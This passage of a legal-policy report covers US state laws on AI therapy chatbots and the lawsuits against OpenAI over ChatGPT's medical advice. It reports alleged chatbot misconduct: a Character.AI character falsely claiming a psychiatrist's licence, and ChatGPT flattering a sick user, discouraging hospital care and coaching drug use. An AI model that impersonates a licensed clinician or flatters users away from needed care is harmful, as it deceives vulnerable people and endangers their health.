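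Utah permits mental health chatbots but regulates how they operate. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) apply to generative AI that holds conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist, if the supplier claims, "or a reasonable person would believe", that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. This test could cover ChatGPT even though OpenAI does not market it as therapy.

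A company covered by the Utah law must tell users that the chatbot is an AI before they first use it, again after seven days away, and whenever they ask. It may not sell users' health information or what they type, and it may share health information only in limited cases. It also may not use what they type to choose or tailor advertisements, except those for the chatbot itself. If the law covered ChatGPT, these limits could matter more to OpenAI than the fines of up to $2,500 per violation, because they protect everything a Utah user types, not only messages about health.

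Utah also offers companies a defence against claims of unlicensed practice. To use it, a company must file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company responds to acute danger, and how it tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. The standard is demanding, but consulting clinicians strengthens a company's legal position in Utah, whereas it might weaken that position in Nevada.

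The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) covers every health profession. It lets licensing boards act against companies whose AI uses protected titles such as "M.D.", or otherwise implies that a licensed human is giving the advice. The bill applies to advertising and to the AI's "functionality", and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. Under this law, ChatGPT may answer a question about stress but may not pose as a psychologist. Role-play is a harder case, because the text makes no exception for when ChatGPT introduces itself as a psychiatrist after a user asks it to act as one. Nevada's rule on statements by AI systems applies only if the company "knowingly" caused or programmed the statement.

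The California law may have changed little about the misuse of doctors' titles. Staff at the Medical Board of California concluded in its *Legislative Analysis* (2025) that the Medical Practice Act already prohibited this conduct. The board recorded no opposition to the bill.

### Laws passed in 2026

More states followed, but the number depends on what counts as a ban. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois Act almost word for word in June, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the maker of a mental health app. Tennessee's law is much narrower than a ban. It forbids advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, sets a penalty of $5,000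 per violation, and allows private suits.

Colorado's law, in force since August, allows only licensed professionals to deliver psychotherapy. It also bars chatbots from implying that confidentiality rules such as HIPAA protect what users tell them, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health*. Users of consumer products such as ChatGPT Health could easily assume, mistakenly, that they have this protection.

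California's Senate Bill 903 would have gone further than the state's law on titles by requiring a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice in mental health treatment, as So reported in August in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

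### Enforcement under older laws

States can also act against chatbots without a new AI statute. On 9 December 2025 a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and twelve other companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. The coalition had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The attorneys general told the companies that "it is illegal to provide mental health advice without a license", citing the licensing laws of five states. They also asked for permanent on-screen warnings, independent audits and safety tests before release.

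The attorneys general's letter describes the law too broadly. Friends and self-help writers give mental health advice without a licence, and licensing laws generally reserve only professional practice and professional titles for licence holders. The letter is better read as a warning than as a statement of settled law. Illinois's attorney general signed it, but its examples do not include the Illinois Act.

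In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to AI characters. An investigator found a character called Emilie, described as a "doctor of psychiatry", and told it that he felt sad, empty and unmotivated. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026) reports that the chatbot offered to schedule an assessment, said it could prescribe medication and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the state alleges unlicensed practice under its Medical Practice Act and asked for a preliminary injunction.

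Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer (*Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*). That defence is reasonable for an obviously fictional character, but weaker when a chatbot gives a licence number to someone describing symptoms of depression, because the number contradicts the disclaimer. A win for Pennsylvania on these facts would not establish that ChatGPT practises medicine when it answers a health question without claiming a licence.

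In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the states relied on consumer protection law. Such claims let a state challenge what OpenAI tells the public about safety without proving that a chatbot practised a profession.

### Whether the bans protect people

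Supporters of the bans argue that someone in a mental health crisis will have trouble judging whether a chatbot is competent. A licensed therapist has training, a duty of confidentiality and a board that can take the licence away. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which campaigned for that state's law, argues in *AI regulation in Nevada* that companies were offering "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability.

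The attorneys general cited reports linking chatbots to suicides, a murder-suicide and hospital admissions for psychosis. These reports do not establish how often such harm occurs or whether the chatbot caused it. The best-known cases involve companion characters and general chatbots, including ChatGPT, rather than apps sold as therapy. The evidence is therefore stronger support for regulating chatbots generally than for laws that apply most clearly to therapy apps.

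Critics reply that the alternative to a chatbot is often no treatment. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government designates as short of mental health professionals. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The best evidence that a chatbot could be such a treatment is a trial of Therabot, built by researchers at Dartmouth, who published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Among 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. But the researchers had built Therabot for treatment and monitored its messages, so the trial is only weak evidence about ChatGPT's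 safety and effectiveness.

The Illinois Act has no exemption for clinical studies. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited one, which would let the state gather evidence without allowing every app onto the market.

Slingshot AI stopped offering its therapy app, Ash, in Illinois after the Act passed. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people who downloaded the app there saw a message urging them to write to their legislators. In it, Slingshot argued that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Slingshot has an obvious interest in this argument, but the Act does give companies a reason to avoid calling their products therapy. Those that do so openly have to leave the state, while their former users can still use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million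 people worldwide, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Professional interest is also a motive for the bans. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) lists protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers among the law's benefits. The safety concerns may still be valid, but this is a reason to look closely at restrictions that go beyond preventing deception and demonstrated danger. The case for banning chatbots from falsely claiming a licence is much stronger, since patients lose nothing when those claims stop.

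### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI agrees with the states on impersonation. In its April 2026 policy blueprint, it called for a ban on automated systems "representing themselves as licensed clinicians", so that people know when they are talking to a machine. The ban would have little effect on OpenAI, because ChatGPT does not depend on claiming a licence and California already forbids such claims. OpenAI did not say in the blueprint whether a chatbot that makes no such claim should be allowed to provide therapy, which is the main question the Illinois Act leaves open.

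OpenAI argued that disclosure rules should not interfere with routine tools such as transcription, and that blanket requirements cause "notification fatigue", but Illinois requires written notice and consent for transcription. A therapy recording can contain a client's most private statements, so there is a good case for asking first, even if a hospital need not disclose every piece of software it uses.

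OpenAI also wants states to run "regulatory sandboxes", in which clinicians and health systems test AI for a limited time under supervision. A state could relax specified professional-practice rules for the trial, and regulators could stop any deployment that proved too dangerous. OpenAI wants common national guardrails for these trials and no state-by-state approval to enter the market. In Illinois, such a trial could produce evidence on AI therapy that the current ban makes hard to collect. OpenAI designed the proposal for clinical settings, so it would not cover people who ask consumer ChatGPT for help at home.

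### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and directed agencies to look for ways to pre-empt them, or override them with federal law. The order did not cancel any state statute. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption move since then and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November. EPIC is right that a president acting alone cannot do so. An agency can pre-empt state law where Congress has given it the power, but no federal statute clearly gives an agency power over who may practise therapy.

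Congress could override the state therapy laws, but it does not appear to have done so by the start of December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with a three-year override in June 2026. The override would apply to state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

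An override limited to development would probably leave most of these statutes in force. Illinois regulates who may offer therapy, and California regulates claims to a professional licence. Both rely on the states' long-standing power to license professions, as do most of the other therapy bans, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*. Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" to provide care is more vulnerable to an override because a company could argue that it regulates how AI is built. Utah's disclosure requirements face a different risk because the executive order singles out state laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment.

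## Who is liable when a medical answer does harm

Regulators can fine a company or make it change a product, but an injured user who wants compensation usually has to sue. In at least four lawsuits filed in 2026, plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of causing harm through ChatGPT's medical or mental health advice. The accounts below are their allegations, which OpenAI disputes and no jury has tested.

### The lawsuits

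Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025 after combining alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026. They allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, coached him on drug use for months and recommended the fatal mixture. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They want damages and a court order pausing OpenAI's healthcare products, including ChatGPT Health.

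Press accounts differ on who first mentioned Xanax. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that ChatGPT suggested it unprompted, as a remedy for nausea. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student* reports that Nelson had asked whether Xanax could help. The family's lawyers use "unprompted" for the dose in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, which is consistent with both accounts. A jury might blame a chatbot less for answering a question about a drug than for bringing it up. ChatGPT called the mixture risky but allegedly never told Nelson that it could kill him.

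Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued in July 2026. He alleges that GPT-4o discouraged him from getting medical care in the weeks before a near-fatal pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) contains eight claims, covering product liability, negligence, unlicensed practice, unfair competition and invasion of privacy, and one against Altman personally. Winters wants damages. He also wants GPT-4o destroyed, requests for diagnosis or treatment automatically refused, and ChatGPT Health paused until independent auditors find it safe.

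Ten weeks before Winters sued, Nelson's parents had also sought to hold a general chatbot liable for bad medical advice, with some of the same lawyers. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* was therefore wrong to repeat a description of his suit as the first known case of this kind. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, *The New York Times* made a narrower claim, that Winters appeared to be the first plaintiff to sue over advice about a diagnosed condition. That claim also needs care, because although Winters had diagnosed bowel and prostate conditions, the advice at the centre of his case concerned dizziness, which ChatGPT itself attributed to a nervous-system disorder.

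Two later suits also allege unlicensed practice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a man who says ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. In October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued in California over her death earlier in the year. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so the epilepsy case may involve a newer model. If so, OpenAI could not repeat its response to the Nelson suit that the version involved is no longer available.

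### Why these are not malpractice cases

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the two had a professional relationship, that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful practitioner, and that this caused the injury. ChatGPT has no licence and belongs to no profession, so a court has no professional standard to judge it by. Plaintiffs may not want malpractice law to apply anyway. California, for example, caps malpractice damages for pain and suffering, but only for licensed providers.

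Malpractice law works better when a hospital uses ChatGPT for Healthcare, because a clinician decides what to do with the answer. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation without checking it can be sued for malpractice. OpenAI's April 2026 blueprint relies on this arrangement and holds clinicians responsible for diagnosis and treatment. But it proposes no rule for harm from answers to consumers, who may have no clinician involved.

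### What the plaintiffs must prove

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that OpenAI owed users a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable company would have, and caused the injury. The dispute is mainly about the company's conduct. Winters alleges, for instance, that Altman cut months of safety testing to a few days so that GPT-4o could launch in May 2024 ahead of a competitor's model.

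Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits were greater. OpenAI would then have to justify GPT-4o's memory, its flattery and a design that let medical conversations continue indefinitely. Winters argues that a safer design was available, since ChatGPT already refused some requests for copyrighted material.

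*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos et al., 2025) partly supports this argument. Physicians assessed four chatbots' answers to 222 primary care questions and rated 13% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude. The gap suggests that a safer chatbot was feasible at the time. But the study appeared in late July 2025, after Nelson's death and Winters's embolism, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew beforehand. The physicians also graded single answers, whereas both suits concern advice that allegedly worsened over months.

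To prove failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that OpenAI knew or could have known of a danger, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. Winters may struggle to prove the last point, because he had already ignored people who told him to go to hospital. His best reply is that he followed ChatGPT's instructions closely, so he would probably have listened if ChatGPT had told him to see a doctor.

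The unlicensed-practice claim uses licensing laws to prove negligence. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury and protect people like the plaintiff. OpenAI could rebut the presumption by showing it acted with reasonable care. Winters relies on the state's old ban on practising medicine without a licence and on its newer law against AI systems that imply they are licensed. The newer law took effect on 1 January 2026, months after he was injured, so the older ban is the stronger basis.

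It is unclear whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a medical question. A similar dispute is under way about legal advice. The insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence because ChatGPT helped a woman who was trying to reopen a settled disability claim and went on to file 21 motions. After the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit against the insurer. OpenAI says Nippon Life's suit has no merit, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

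### Winters's case, step by step

When Winters asked ChatGPT about a numb thigh in October 2024, it told him when to get medical attention and said it was important to consult a healthcare provider. By early 2025 it was drawing up treatment plans and supplement doses for him, and reminding him less often to seek professional care. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned a neurologist in June 2025, and said that medication could help "with a skilled provider", though both references were brief. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* therefore overstates the allegation by saying that ChatGPT told Winters to see a doctor only in one early conversation.

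The serious symptoms began on 4 June 2025 with a dizzy spell. Four days later Winters became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. Paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. When he was at home, ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and endorsed his decision to rest in a recliner. It told him he was already doing "90%" of what a specialist clinic would recommend. On 10 June, unable to stand, he photographed the distance from the bathroom floor to his chair, and ChatGPT explained how to get back to the chair instead of telling him to call for help.

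Later that month Winters wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". About two weeks before the embolism, it suggested his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. Hours before the emergency, he reported groin tenderness, and ChatGPT told him it was probably "not something dangerous". On the morning of 13 July he called 911, and doctors found large clots in both lungs.

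Winters's doctors gave him useful evidence on causation. They concluded that the embolism had developed because he had moved so little, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia. But they also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If he already had clots in early June, ChatGPT's advice to rest did not cause the first of them, though a doctor who examined him that month might have found them in time. His claim about delayed care may therefore be stronger than his claim that the advice caused the embolism.

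OpenAI can also argue that Winters would have stayed in the recliner anyway. By his own account, moving around the house made him feel faint, and the paramedics' reassurance may have influenced him too. ChatGPT advised him on combining the antidepressants Lexapro and nortriptyline, which require a prescription, so OpenAI will probably ask whether a clinician was treating him and what that clinician advised. To prove causation in California, Winters must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in his injury, but it need not be the only cause.

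Winters's own choices would more likely reduce his damages than defeat his claim. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, even in strict liability cases. If a jury set the damages at $2 million and found Winters 30% responsible, he would receive $1.4 million. His wife, who is a registered nurse, and his church gave him some reason to doubt the chatbot. Winters answers that ChatGPT worked against their advice, for example by telling him that most people, "even doctors", misunderstood his condition. A jury that believed him could treat his refusal to get help as part of the harm ChatGPT did.

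The complaint also has some drafting problems. It relies on statutes for people suing on behalf of someone who has died, although Winters survived. Its argument about consumer expectations concerns a chatbot that encourages delusions, but he describes a different injury. Courts usually let plaintiffs correct such problems.

The request to pause ChatGPT Health is harder to justify, because OpenAI launched the product six months after Winters's embolism and he does not claim to have used it. He argues that it is built on GPT-4o's foundations and cites the Mount Sinai finding that it missed over half of emergencies, but that figure came from only two conditions. A court would probably want evidence about the current product before halting it for everyone. The automatic refusals he wants would also stop ChatGPT from helping people whose questions it answers well.

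### How far disclaimers protect OpenAI

In response to Winters, OpenAI said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. It said that attributing people's medical decisions to chatbots alone oversimplifies the issue. It also pointed to its terms of service, under which ChatGPT should not be used for diagnosis or treatment, and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care.

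A disclaimer can help OpenAI by warning users of a danger, but only if the warning is adequate. Winters says that the label on GPT-4o told users only that the model could make mistakes and that they should check important information. That warns a sick person about occasional wrong facts, but not that ChatGPT may argue against going to hospital or may remind them less often to see a doctor as a conversation goes on. Winters would have found a specific warning beside the answer about his groin far more useful than a sentence in the terms of service.

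The terms protect OpenAI even less as a contract. Since the 1960s, California courts have refused to let manufacturers use contract terms to avoid strict liability for injuries to consumers. Companies can sometimes exclude liability for ordinary negligence, as gyms do, but not where the service is important to the public and the customer has no real power to negotiate. The leading case, *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), concerned a hospital that made patients sign away their right to sue. OpenAI would reply that ChatGPT is not a hospital, but its own claims about how many people depend on ChatGPT for health information would weaken that reply.

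OpenAI can also argue that users who sought medical advice were misusing the product. In October 2025 it revised its usage policy to prohibit tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. *A New Mental Health Rx?* (McKay, 2025) summarised the change as a ban on using OpenAI's products for medical advice. However, the revision came after Nelson and Winters were harmed, and Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, said at the time that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. Misuse is also a weak defence when a company can foresee it. OpenAI published figures on millions of daily health questions within three months of the revision, and it now invites users to connect their medical records.

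One court has given disclaimers considerable weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as an embezzler. The judge found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned about errors. But the journalist had the original court document and quickly established that the story was false, while someone who is ill at home has no comparable way to check a diagnosis. Defamation law also depends on how a reader understands a statement, which is not the test for a defective product.

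Winters could use the safety improvements OpenAI cites in its newer models as evidence that the company could have made GPT-4o safer. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that this bar does not apply to strict liability. A California law in force since January 2026 also prevents AI developers from using the defense that a system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and blame the user.

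### Whether an answer is a product or protected speech

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had judged safe by relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

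OpenAI can argue that bad advice from ChatGPT is like a bad page in that encyclopaedia. The plaintiffs can reply that the publisher printed another author's work for a general audience, whereas ChatGPT composed its answers for one person from his symptoms and medical history, which makes it more like an instrument than a book in this respect.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* gave plaintiffs an early success. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. That question was still open when the parties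 agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider it.

Winters's complaint shows how difficult the judge's distinction is to apply. Stored memories, flattery and the lack of an automatic stop are features of the app. But any harm they did Winters came from their effect on what ChatGPT told him about his dizziness and his groin, and a court could regard those statements as ideas. His negligence claims do not require ChatGPT to be a product, but OpenAI could raise the First Amendment against them too. The plaintiffs would then point out that free speech has never been a general defence to malpractice, even for doctors who only gave advice.

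### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post. The protection does not cover content the company helped to create, even in part.

For that reason, it is doubtful that the law applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that a language model responds to a user's prompt by recombining text written by other people, much as a search engine selects extracts from web pages. This argument is most persuasive when ChatGPT quotes a website, and much less so for the advice Winters received about his "recliner-based micro-recovery", which ChatGPT appears to have composed for him. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that the law might not cover AI-generated content,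 but remarks at a hearing do not bind any court.

The two defences also conflict to some extent. The more OpenAI presents ChatGPT's answers as its own protected expression, the harder it becomes to argue that someone else provided them. OpenAI could avoid the conflict by relying on users' right to receive information, but that would not establish who created the answer.

### The Raine case and the coordinated suits

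OpenAI has raised Section 230 in the suit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. They sued that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its November reply, OpenAI denied causing his death, said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and argued that he had broken its terms of use. OpenAI is making similar arguments about medical advice.

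On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI, over the objection of Raine's father. The order, published in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused challenges to the complaints until a judge was assigned to the group. It did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether Section 230 protects it. The Nelson and Winters suits came later, in the same county court. If they join the group, one judge could decide both questions for the suicide and medical-advice cases.
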